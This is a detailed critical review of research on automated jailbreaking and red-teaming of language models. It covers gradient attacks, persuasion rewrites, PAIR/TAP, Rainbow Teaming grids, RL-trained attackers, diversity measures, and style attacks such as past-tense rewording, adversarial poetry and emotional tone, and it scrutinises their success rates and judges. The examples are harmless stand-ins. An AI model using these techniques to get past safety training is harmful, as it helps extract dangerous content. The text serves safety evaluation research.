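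This explanation is plausible but untested. The appendix gives no success rate for GCG with a system prompt, and AutoDAN-Zhu's larger drop shows that COLD-Attack was not unusually fragile. Guo and colleagues suggest combining COLD-Attack with GCG-style decoding. On their conference poster, they list the missing system prompt as a limitation and describe fluent, diverse and effective attacks under a strong system prompt as an open problem. They did not repeat the sentiment and insertion experiments with system prompts, so those results apply to models without one, which companies seldom deploy.

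### Later work

COLD-Attack has since become a standard baseline for newer attacks. *NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on five open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3. At its default settings, its success rate averaged 54.2% across the models and two automatic judges. Giving it 20 times as many optimisation steps accounted for less than six points of that. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower results to better safety training in the newer models and stricter settings for generating responses. They were promoting a rival attack and had no reason to tune COLD-Attack for the new models, so its best result may be higher.

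The choice of judge made a large difference here as well. On Qwen3, one automatic judge gave COLD-Attack a success rate of 54% and the other 27%. On Llama 3, Huang and colleagues also had three commercial models judge the responses. GPT-4o counted 67% as successes, Gemini 2.5 Pro 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32%. These gaps are as large as the biggest sentiment effect in the original paper, which was measured with GPT-4 as the only judge.

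COLD-Attack's prompts transferred poorly to larger models. When Huang and colleagues sent them to DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, two models from early 2025, no more than 7% succeeded under either automatic judge.

Huang and colleagues trace part of the weakness to the success energy. Llama 3 usually opens its answers with "Here", so a search for a prompt that makes it begin with "Sure" optimizes partly for a word that has nothing to do with harm. They argue that any fixed opening restricts the search to a small share of the responses that would count as a jailbreak. COLD-Attack could in principle use a different success energy and keep its other constraints, since its framework accepts any term with a usable gradient.

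Other researchers have combined energy functions with sampling for different goals. *StealthRank* (2025) uses an energy function and Langevin dynamics to generate text that manipulates how a language model ranks items. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) uses a related approach for prompt injection. Its energy comes from a classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Its sampler proposes changes to actual words and accepts or rejects each one, so it needs no soft sequence.

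## Varied attacks made by rewriting and by diversity search

COLD-Attack uses gradients, so it needs the weights of an open model. A tester who sees only a chatbot's replies can still vary attacks deliberately, usually by having a second language model write them. Researchers call this automated red teaming, after the practice of attacking one's own system to find its faults.

### Rewriting, feedback loops and chained transformations

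The simplest of these methods rewrites each request once. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) compiled persuasion techniques from social science and had a language model apply them to harmful requests, producing what they called persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP). According to *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, the list has 40 techniques in 13 strategies. An appeal to expertise might turn the fern question into "Botanists recommend repotting ferns every two years, so how do I repot mine?" The tester picks the technique beforehand and can sort the results by technique. But the rewritten question is also longer and contains a new claim, so one technique changes several attributes at once.

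PAP succeeded on more than 92% of requests within ten trials against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. As with COLD-Attack's best-of-eight result, the success rate for a single trial could be much lower, in this case as low as 22%.

*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) applied the five most effective techniques to each of the 200 standard requests in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, to produce 1,000 prompts. Using every technique on every request prevents differences in topic from distorting the comparison between techniques. But the five most effective techniques on one model may miss another model's weaknesses, because *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that models differ in which persuasion principles work on them.

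PAIR, a method from 2023, adds a feedback loop. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacker revises the prompt based on the reply. TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, explores several revisions at each step and drops the unpromising ones. As Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rainbow Teaming*, both methods work on one request at a time and do not try to cover a range of styles.

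This makes their output a poor basis for comparing styles. The attacker changes its approach only after a failure, so whatever it tries first succeeds on the easy requests, and it tries later approaches only on the hard ones. A style that the attacker favours early on will look more effective than it is.

The third route is to build an attack from small text transformations, as *h4rm3l* (2024) does. If $t_1, \dots, t_k$ are transformations and $x$ is the seed request, the attack prompt is

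$$x' = t_k(\cdots t_2(t_1(x))).$$

The order matters because putting the fern question in capitals and then adding a greeting leaves the greeting in lower case, while the reverse order capitalises both. A program can search over such chains, and a tester can remove one step to see what it contributed. The benchmark covered six models from 2024, and its results were very uneven. One previously published attack succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-3.5 and at most 4% of the time against each of the other five.

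### A grid of attributes

Quality-diversity search looks for the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall. Samvelyan and colleagues introduced it to red teaming in 2024 with Rainbow Teaming. The method keeps an archive of prompts in a 10-by-10 grid, one per cell, with categories of harm along one axis and attack styles, such as slang, role play and misspelling, along the other.

Every round starts with a prompt from the archive and a different cell to aim for. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's category and then its style. If the result is too similar to its parent, the method discards it. Otherwise the target model replies to it, and a judge compares this reply with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The method keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply. The judge compares pairs because a numerical score has a maximum, and once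 a prompt reaches it, no better prompt can displace it. The method also computes a score for each cell with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, but uses it only to aim more rounds at low-scoring cells.

This harmless example, with invented scores, shows why filling cells and finding strong attacks are different goals. Suppose a cookery chatbot should decline gardening questions, and a tester wants to know which wordings of "How do I repot a fern?" it answers anyway. A score from 0 to 1 rates how much usable advice the reply contains, and anything above 0.5 counts as a success. In each cell below, the number before the slash is the best score from a search that looks only for high scores, and the number after it is the best score from a search that tries to fill the grid. A dash marks an empty cell.

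| | Cheerful | Neutral | Anxious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – / 0.1 | – / 0.0 | – / 0.2 |
| Formal | – / 0.3 | – / 0.2 | – / 0.6 |
| Verse | 1.0 / 0.7 | 0.9 / 0.6 | – / – |

The score-chasing search reaches a higher top score (1.0 against 0.7), and all of its stored prompts work, but it covers only two of the nine cells (22%). The grid-filling search covers eight (89%). Only three of its eight prompts work, but one of them is a formal, anxious question that the other search never tried. Its one empty cell may mean that the chatbot resists anxious verse, or that the search never wrote any.

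If the grid-filling search finds a formal, anxious wording that scores 0.7, the new wording replaces the one that scores 0.6. The search discards a formal, anxious wording that scores 0.5, even though it scores higher than every plain one.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in Rainbow Teaming's archive worked against Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% against Mistral and Vicuna, with GPT-4 as the judge. The archive has 100 cells and keeps only the winning prompt in each, chosen from an average of 20 candidates. The 92% is therefore the share of cells in which the search eventually found a working prompt.

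Samvelyan and colleagues also compared their method, Rainbow Teaming, with PAIR on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Both methods used the same model to write prompts. With Llama Guard as the judge, Rainbow Teaming jailbroke the target on 41 requests and PAIR on 11, but under JailbreakBench's own classifier the counts fell to 7 and 1.

How often the archive's prompts succeed also depends on the model used to find them. Prompts found on Llama 2 worked 64% of the time on Mistral, while prompts found on Mistral worked 1% of the time on Llama 2. A tester who builds a varied attack set on an easily attacked model may wrongly conclude that a more robust one is nearly immune.

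A full grid can still hold much the same prompt in every cell. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed Rainbow Teaming's similarity check, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the archive's Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused effective prompts under different labels. Rainbow Teaming also doesn't check that a prompt has the style its cell calls for. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this design because a classifier could mislabel prompts and a model choosing its own styles might neglect some.

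### Newer grids and what coverage means

*Rainbow Teaming* has had many successors. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes the original as limited by keeping one prompt per cell and relying on slow pairwise judging. Other successors changed the axes. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used a 625-cell grid whose axes are how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority its writer claims. A language model rates each finished prompt on both scales, so these attributes are measured after the rewriting.

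Munshi and colleagues compared PAIR and TAP with MAP-Elites, the grid search that Rainbow Teaming also builds on. They gave each method a budget of 15,000 queries and placed all the prompts on one grid. The table shows the share of cells filled and the number of cells with a harm score above 0.5.

| Search | Llama 3 8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 42% / 255 | 26% / 68 | 30% / 0 |
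| PAIR | 61% / 291 | 63% / 73 | 59% / 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 63% / 370 | 36% / 146 | 72% / 0 |

PAIR covered almost as much of the grid as MAP-Elites on Llama 3 and far more on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, although it has no instruction to spread out. An attribute left to chance can therefore vary a good deal. MAP-Elites still found twice as many harmful cells on GPT-OSS-20B. (A row for GCG in the same results lists 173 harmful cells on Llama 3 but a coverage of only 45 cells, so at least one of those figures is wrong.)

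GPT-5-Mini had the highest coverage of the three models but no harmful cells. Its scores averaged 0.47 and peaked at 0.50, so the count of harmful cells depends heavily on the threshold. The QD-Score, a common summary that adds up the scores of all filled cells, can mislead here because many middling scores can outweigh fewer high ones. GPT-5-Mini's QD-Score was 213 and GPT-OSS-20B's was 166, which makes GPT-5-Mini look more vulnerable even though GPT-OSS-20B had 146 harmful cells.

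Coverage percentages from different grids are not comparable either. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) reports 36 filled cells out of 216, or 16.7%, on a grid of strategy, encoding and length. Merging the six length bins into one could raise this percentage but not lower it, even with no new attacks. Papers also differ in what they count as a successful cell. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) counts any harmful reply as a success, even if it is unrelated to the request.

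### Why a reward for success alone collapses

Another approach trains the attacker with reinforcement learning. A model produces attempts, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earned more. If the reward depends only on success, the best policy is to always use the most successful prompt. Suppose three wordings earn average rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Using the first every time earns 0.9 on average, and any mixture earns less, so training pushes the other two out even though they are nearly as good. If all three earned the same, a mixture would earn no more than a single wording.

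The training procedure can speed this up. A popular algorithm called GRPO generates a group of attacks for the same request and weights each by

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If one attack in ten succeeds, its weight is nine times as large as each failure's. The attacker is pulled strongly towards one lucky wording, and at the next round it produces more of the same.

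Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, changed the reward. Their attacker $\pi$ writes a prompt $x$, the target gives a reply $y$, and training maximises the expected value of

$$R(y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x).$$

$R$ is the harmfulness of the reply. The second term keeps the attacker close to an ordinary language model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which discourages gibberish, and the third rewards randomness. The novelty terms $B_i$ are lower for prompts that resemble the attacker's earlier ones in wording or meaning, so the reward for a successful prompt shrinks each time the attacker reuses it.

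In the main test, the attacker added a few words to truncated film reviews to make GPT-2 continue them with toxic text. Training with the novelty reward produced about as many toxic continuations as ordinary reinforcement learning, with more varied prompts. Hong and colleagues measured that variety by Self-BLEU and embedding distance, the same quantities they had rewarded, so the result shows that the training worked but not whether the attacks found more kinds of weakness. GPT-2 has no refusal training, so this part of the study tests provoked toxicity rather than jailbreaks.

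Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attackers with GRPO at Microsoft and found that the attackers still collapsed onto a narrow set of framings. Two remedies that keep the choice of individual tokens more random did little, since an attacker can vary its wording without changing its framing. One improved diversity slightly but was hard to tune, and the other stabilised the randomness but left the dominant strategy unchanged.

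Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, replaced the goal of maximising reward with that of sampling each prompt in proportion to its reward. The three wordings above would then appear 36%, 32% and 32% of the time. Earlier versions of this idea had to estimate the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, which destabilised training. Kwon and colleagues avoid it by comparing two prompts at a time and minimising

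$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2,$$

in which the constant cancels. Their attacker produced 134 unique attacks, against 17 for the earlier method, with a success rate of 92%. They also give no reward to prompts containing very improbable tokens, which makes fluency a condition of the search.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combined trained attackers with a grid of 14 harm categories and 11 styles. They ask an attacker for category $c$ and style $s$, and the reward for its prompt $x$ is the expected value of

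$$p(c \mid x, y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x, y),$$

where $r$ is the probability that the reply is harmful and the other factors are the judges' confidence that the category and style came out as requested. A request for slang that comes back in plain English earns almost nothing, even if it jailbreaks the target.

This method filled 96% to 98% of the cells on three open models, compared with 74% to 80% for attackers trained to sample in proportion to reward and 40% to 66% for Rainbow Teaming. Rainbow Teaming's low figure suggests that many of its prompts do not match the style or category assigned to their cells, though Wang and colleagues ran it themselves as a baseline, on a different grid. Their own method's gain comes mostly from filling more cells. On Llama 3.1, the QD-Score per filled cell is about 0.7 for both their method and proportional sampling.

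An attacker rewarded by a style judge may learn that judge's quirks. Wang and colleagues therefore had a different model relabel the styles. Every method's QD-Score fell, but the lead over proportional sampling changed little, rising from 22 to 25 points on Llama 3.1 and falling from 29 to 26 on Qwen2.5.

The methods differ in how much they reveal about any one attribute:

| Method | Set in advance | Measured during or after the search | Left to chance |
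|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | Persuasion technique | Success | Length, fluency, tone |
| PAIR and TAP | The request | Success | Strategy, style, length |
| *h4rm3l* | Transformations and their order | Success | Fluency, coherence |
| Rainbow Teaming | Harm category, style | Success, shared wording | Whether the style came out as requested, tone |
| Munshi and colleagues | The grid's two scales | Indirectness, claimed authority, harm | Other features of wording |
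| Hong and colleagues | A preference for novelty | Success, wording, embedding distance | Which attributes vary |
| Wang and colleagues | Harm category, style | Success, category, style | Length, tone, position |

None of them changes one attribute while holding the rest of the prompt fixed, so their archives can show where a model fails but not which attribute causes the failure.

### Measuring diversity

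The measures that take the least compute count shared wording. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and a set of prompts with many distinct n-grams contains little repetition. Self-BLEU also uses n-gram overlap. Both measures treat "How do I repot a fern?" and "What is the best way to move a fern to a bigger pot?" as very different because they share no run of three words, even though a model that answers one would surely answer the other.

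Embedding distance tries to capture meaning: prompts that mean similar things should have embeddings close together, and a varied set should be spread out. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much of this spread survives training:

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

$d_b(u)$ is the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request $b$ after $u$ training updates. In three runs that rewarded only success, this distance fell by 37% to 39%, while the share of requests on which the first attack worked rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Hypothetical framing grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end.

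Part of that fall is due to the attacks getting longer during training, since longer texts tend to have embeddings that lie closer together. Among attacks of similar length, the spread fell by 28% to 32%.

The runs also show that embedding distance does not always reflect the variety of strategies. At the last checkpoint, 79% of one run's successful attacks used hypothetical framing, while another run's were spread over four strategies, with none above 32%. Embedding spread had fallen by almost the same amount in both runs, 36% and 38%. The strategy labels came from the same encoder as the distances, so a human labeller might judge the difference in strategies differently.

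*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a follow-up experiment also by Tava, found that a measure of shared wording did not detect the collapse. The embedding spread fell by 29% to 48% under three training set-ups, but the distance based on three-word runs stayed within 4% of its starting value. This distance started near its maximum because attacks on the same request shared few three-word runs, and they still shared few after they had converged. Yet between 62% and 92% of the attacks came to begin with a single four-word opening. Each set-up was run only once.

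Counting filled cells comes closer to measuring variety in strategy, since a person has named the categories, but it covers only the categories that person listed. Two styles may exploit the same weakness, and the grid has no cell for a weakness that none of its axes describe. A more direct test is to repair the model against one group of attacks and see whether the others still work.

### Training on varied attacks

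Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives of attack prompts, trained Llama 2 to refuse the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it on the other three. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench also fell, from 14% to zero, so the training carried over to attacks from another method. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge dropped by less than one percentage point.

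However, the three test archives came from the same kind of search against the same untrained model, so they contained static attacks of a familiar type. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search again on the trained model, it reached a success rate of 39%, down from 92% but still more than 100 times the rate for the held-out prompts. The experiment also does not show how much variety contributed, because they did not train a second model on an equal number of similar prompts.

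Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in alternation. With their stronger attacker, the defender's failure rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on the HarmBench benchmark and from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest. On DAN, a collection of older role-play jailbreaks, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suggest that the drop was smaller on DAN because the attacker used few framings, but they did not test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker. The defender also answered fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 99.2% to 88.8%.

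Tava's follow-up casts doubt on how much a defender gains from brief training on such attacks. Towards the end of the run in which the defender kept learning, 57% to 65% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 51% to 67% against a defender that never changed. The attacks on the unchanged defender became less varied sooner, so training the defender may delay this narrowing, although two runs with identical settings had already diverged before the defender's first update. Each defender update was short, and longer training might have done more.

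## Experiments that change only the style of a request

A paired experiment comes closer than a search archive to showing which attribute of a prompt causes a failure. The tester writes the same request in two styles, sends both versions to the same model and has the same judge score both replies. Each request serves as its own comparison, so differences in topic cancel out. If $b$ of the $n$ requests succeed only in the new style and $c$ succeed only in the plain one, the change in ASR is

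$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{styled}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{plain}} = \frac{b - c}{n}.$$

Requests that succeed in both styles, or in neither, don't affect it.

Changing a request's style also changes other things, and any of them could explain the difference in results. In verse, "How do I repot a fern?" might become "My fern has filled its pot from side to side; how do I move it somewhere twice as wide?" The answer is the same, but the couplet is three times as long, adds that the plant has outgrown its pot, and leaves out the word "repot".

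### Earlier tests of wording and tense

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, each with 20 variants: six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings and five translations. The table shows, in percentage points, how some of the variants changed the share of requests that four models fulfilled.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
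|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request (%) | 30 | 35 | 18 | 67 |
| Phrased as a question | +2 | −1 | −1 | −13 |
| Slang | +12 | +9 | −4 | −11 |
| Technical terms | +19 | +10 | +17 | +16 |
| Misspellings | +5 | +1 | +12 | +2 |
| Logical appeal | +60 | +43 | +67 | +13 |

Slang made GPT-4o more compliant and Mistral less compliant, so a test containing only slang would narrow the gap between them. Technical terms raised compliance in all eight models that Xie and colleagues tested this way. A logical appeal had a large effect, but it changes more than style because it adds an argument to the request. With 440 requests, changes of a few points could be due to chance.

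The study judged replies with a small model trained on 7,040 human labels, half of which were for replies to the variants. A reply counted as fulfilment only if it contained substantial help, so one that agreed to the request but supplied nothing counted as a refusal. *MAGIC* (2026) has since used the variants as safety training data, and a model trained on them would probably look more robust to style on this benchmark than it is elsewhere.

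Changing the tense of a request had a much larger effect than most of these styles. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. The fern question, for example, would become "How did people repot ferns?" GPT-4o complied with 1% of the plain requests and 57% of the past-tense ones on the first attempt. The abstract reports 88%, but this counts a request as broken if any of 20 rewordings worked, so 57% is the fairer comparison.

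Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ran a control that most studies of style lack, in which the same model rewrote the same requests in the future tense. With 20 attempts per request, the future tense succeeded on 61% of requests against GPT-4o, compared with 88% for the past tense. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded on only 5%, compared with 53%. Rewording a request as a question can't alone explain such a large gap. But the past tense also changes more than style. It turns a request for instructions into a question about history, which people ask for ordinary reasons, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models treat such questions as more benign.

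The measured effect depended on which model judged the responses. When Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate of past-tense requests fell from 88% to 65% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 25% for Claude. Both rates were still far above those for plain requests.

When refusals of past-tense requests made up 5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's extra training data, the past-tense attack's success rate on new requests fell from 74% to zero. The model also refused more borderline but harmless requests, 22% instead of 3%. When the refusals made up only 2% of the data, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests. The result fits mismatched generalisation well, since a few hundred past-tense examples were enough to extend refusals to a form that earlier training had missed.

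### Adversarial poetry

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on 25 models from nine developers. They work at Icaro Lab, which the news service MLex describes as a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and DEXAI, a company that evaluates AI safety.

In the first experiment, Bisconti and colleagues wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian. Each poem presents a harmful request through imagery and ends with an explicit instruction. Their harmless stand-in for these poems describes a baker's oven and then asks how to make a layered cake. The mean attack success rate across models was 62%, with rates ranging from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They didn't report how the models answered the same 20 requests in prose, so we can't tell how much the verse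 contributed to the 62%.

The second experiment compares each request in prose with the same request in verse. It uses 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 categories of harm. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote each request in verse once, with five of the hand-written poems as style examples. Each model then received all 2,400 prompts, which produced about 60,000 replies in total. The average ASR rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse.

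| Developer | Prose (%) | Verse (%) | Change (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9 | 72.0 | +62.1 | 7.3 |
| Google | 8.9 | 65.8 | +56.9 | 7.4 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 6.3 | 62.2 | +55.9 | 9.8 |
| Mistral | 21.9 | 70.7 | +48.8 | 3.2 |
| Moonshot | 6.1 | 52.2 | +46.2 | 8.6 |
| Meta | 8.3 | 46.5 | +38.2 | 5.6 |
| xAI | 11.9 | 35.0 | +23.1 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 8.7 | +7.0 | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 5.2 | +3.1 | 2.5 |
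| All 25 models | 8.1 | 43.1 | +35.0 | 5.3 |

In their abstract, Bisconti and colleagues report increases of up to 18 times over prose. Only Qwen3-Max fits that figure, with a rate that rose from 2.93% to 55.44%, or about 18.9 times. The next largest ratio is 10.9. In their introduction, they say the increase is up to three times, which matches no maximum in their tables. The overall ratio is 5.3, and the ratios for seven of the nine developers exceed three.

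Ratios are a poor summary of these results because they are largest where the attack success rate for prose is close to zero. GPT-OSS-120B's rate grew almost elevenfold, from 0.8% for prose to 8.9% for poems, but the model still refused most of the poems. The rate for Magistral Medium, a Mistral model, rose from 23% to 77%, which is only a 3.4-fold increase.

The word "universal" in the title is too strong. Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rate fell from 2.3% to 0.6% when requests were written in verse, or from about 27 requests to about seven, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 nano's rate rose by less than one percentage point.

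Bisconti and colleagues also noticed that smaller models tended to resist the hand-written poems better than larger ones from the same developer. They suggest that a weaker model may fail to understand the request in a poem, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to read Base64 in Wei and colleagues' tests. On the hand-written poems, the attack success rates for the three Gemini 2.5 models were 75%, 90% and 100%, from smallest to largest. On the 1,200 converted requests, however, all three rates were between 64.8% and 66.7%. The pattern still held for the GPT-5 family, whose rates rose from 1.5% for the smallest model to 6.1% for the largest.

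Three open models judged each reply as safe or unsafe, and the majority decided. All three were also among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the poems. Five people checked 600 replies, about 1% of the total, although the paper's introduction gives the share as 5%. Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between the people and the judges but give no figure. They call their success rates a probable lower bound because they judged conservatively, but they also note that model judges tend to overcount unsafe replies, which would raise the rates.

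The paper compares the 35-point rise with the roughly 20-point rise that MLCommons found for its own collection of jailbreak techniques. This comparison doesn't show that verse is the stronger attack, because MLCommons used a different evaluation procedure, under which plain requests succeeded 20% of the time.

### Wrapping a request and rewriting it

A tester can add a style to a request by wrapping or rewriting it. Wrapping keeps the request's words and adds text around them, as in "I'm so worried about my plant. How do I repot a fern?" Rewriting replaces the words, as in "I'm terrified my fern will die if I move it to a bigger pot the wrong way. What should I do?" Rewriting can also remove words that trigger refusals, which could explain a drop in refusals even if the style had no effect. Wrapping rules out this explanation because it keeps every word of the request.

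In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) put 512 harmful prompts from three collections into 11 tones, including fearful, polite, curious, flattering and threatening, first by wrapping them in fixed templates and then by having GPT-4.1 rewrite them. On the 200 prompts from HarmBench, the ASR averaged over 16 models was 10% for the original prompts, 20% for the wrapped ones and 36% for the rewritten ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 10.5%, 23.5% and 63%. Wrapping alone raised the average, so tone can matter even when the sensitive words stay in place. The extra rise from rewriting could come from a more natural tone or from softer vocabulary.

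However, these figures probably count a prompt as broken if any of the 11 tones worked, so they don't measure the effect of a single tone. When Panda and Rai report each tone separately, the most successful on HarmBench, curiosity, has a rate of only 13.8%, and the average over all 11 is about 7%, below the 10% for the original prompts. They also describe the increase as showing that "at least one linguistic style" gets through. Repeated attempts alone could raise the rate this way, since eleven independent attempts with a 4% chance each would succeed at least once on 36% of prompts. Panda and Rai did not test 11 neutral rewordings, which would show how much of the increase comes from the extra attempts.

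Even this reading doesn't explain the results on JailbreakHub, the collection with the highest rates, where every tone scored below 13% while the original prompts averaged 32%. Either all 11 tones made the models safer there, or the percentages have different denominators.

The ranking of the tones is more reliable, because every tone was applied to the same prompts and models. Fearful (13.2%) and compassionate (12.2%) wording came close behind curiosity on HarmBench. The rate was 7.8% for polite wording and under 3% for threatening and passive-aggressive wording. The order was similar on MultiJail, the third collection, though most of the rates were lower. An evaluation that used only hostile prompts would therefore make most of these models look safer than one that used fearful or curious prompts.

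Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 remove the added style from the rewritten prompts. The average ASR on HarmBench fell from 36% to 11%, almost exactly the rate for the original prompts, and they take this as evidence that the style caused the increase. But on JailbreakHub, the same treatment lowered the average to about 6%, far below the 32% for the original prompts. GPT-4.1 must have removed something besides the added style from those prompts, and it may have done so on HarmBench too.

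The check of the judge, GPT-4.1, also used only replies to prompts in their original wording, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 judges replies to emotional prompts. Two people and GPT-4.1 labelled 400 replies, and GPT-4.1 missed 6% of those that people had called unethical.

*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to the poetry study, moved further from a pure change of style. The researchers wrote 40 science-fiction stories containing harmful material and asked 26 models to analyse each one using the folklorist Vladimir Propp's scheme for folktales. The mean ASR was 71.3%, and rates for individual models ranged from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5 nano, which had resisted all 20 hand-written poems, failed on 38% of the tales.

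The tales combine a story, an unusual setting and a new task for the model. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the attack's success partly to competing objectives. They predicted that the tales would work better than direct or fictional versions of the same requests, but reported no results for either. The tales' 71.3% success rate can't be compared with the poems' 62%, because both the requests and the judging rule changed. The breakdowns by developer and type of risk are hard to interpret because their captions refer to the ten best-performing prompts, but the overall rate is the same 71.3% as for all 40.

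*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 31 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Direct requests from AILuminate had an ASR of 3.8%. Five kinds of transformed request, in forms such as a theological debate or a stream-of-consciousness memoir, had ASRs between 36.8% and 64.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most robust model at 9.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash was the least robust at 81%. Models from early 2026 were therefore still less robust to requests in unfamiliar forms, and the size of this gap varied widely across developers.

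Unlike the tales, this benchmark pairs transformed requests with direct ones. However, poetry isn't among its five forms, and every form also gives the model an interpretive task, so the increase of more than 50 points reflects the form and the task together. Galisai and colleagues told their judges to mark doubtful replies as unsafe, which widens the gap if transformed requests produce more ambiguous replies than direct ones do.

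### What else changes with the style

The converted poems remain the best evidence about style, since 24 of 25 models complied more often in verse and most of the increases were far too large to be chance. Icaro Lab repeated the result on another model, Qwen3-14B, which complied with 10.4% of AILuminate requests and 46.9% of their verse versions (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*). Bisconti and colleagues' conclusion that "stylistic variation alone" can get around safety mechanisms is harder to establish.

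Some of the rise could come from length. Sorokoletova and colleagues found that the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and none of these studies compares verse with prose of the same length. The poetry experiments also lack a neutral rewrite by the same model, so some of the rise could come from the wording being new. AILuminate's requests are public, and developers may have trained their models to refuse similar ones. GPT-4's rewordings in the COLD-Attack experiments succeeded no more often than the plain requests, which suggests that new wording alone does little. However, that result concerns one model from 2023 and prompts that Guo and colleagues hadn't lengthened on purpose.

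The loss of explicit vocabulary is a stronger rival explanation. DeepSeek-R1 had instructions to use imagery and metaphor as well as verse, and metaphor replaces the words that make a request obviously harmful. Sorokoletova and colleagues noticed that even adding rhyme to a refused request tended to remove those words. The results by topic also fit this explanation. Verse raised the ASR by 45 points for privacy requests but only 25 for sexual content, the smallest increase of the 12 categories. The past-tense attack also did poorly on sexual content, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute its worst results to telltale words that remain after the rewording. Technical terms, which change a request's vocabulary without making it literary, raised compliance in all the models Xie and colleagues tested. But slang also changes the vocabulary and had mixed effects, so vocabulary is unlikely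 to be the full explanation.

Rewriting a request in a new style can also change its meaning. Bisconti and colleagues checked that each poem stayed in its original category of harm and discarded fewer than 1%, but a poem can stay in its category while asking for something vaguer or more detailed. Such changes could raise or lower the ASR. A judge can detect them only by comparing the reply with the seed request, but the judging instructions that Galisai and colleagues published for the later benchmark include the model's reply and not the seed request.

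Selection affects the hand-written poems most. Bisconti and colleagues call them the "Top 20" poems in one table but don't say how many others they tried or how they chose. Claude Opus 4.1 failed on 35% of the hand-written poems but 5% of the converted requests. The two sets cover different topics, so this gap doesn't measure poetic skill, but it shows how much results can differ between a small curated set and a large automatic one. Sorokoletova and colleagues had 20 poems with matching prose versions, covering the same four areas of risk as the original 20. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe replies to seven of the poems and six of the prose versions. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a large effect, but these results don't support the idea that the 62% was mostly due to verse.

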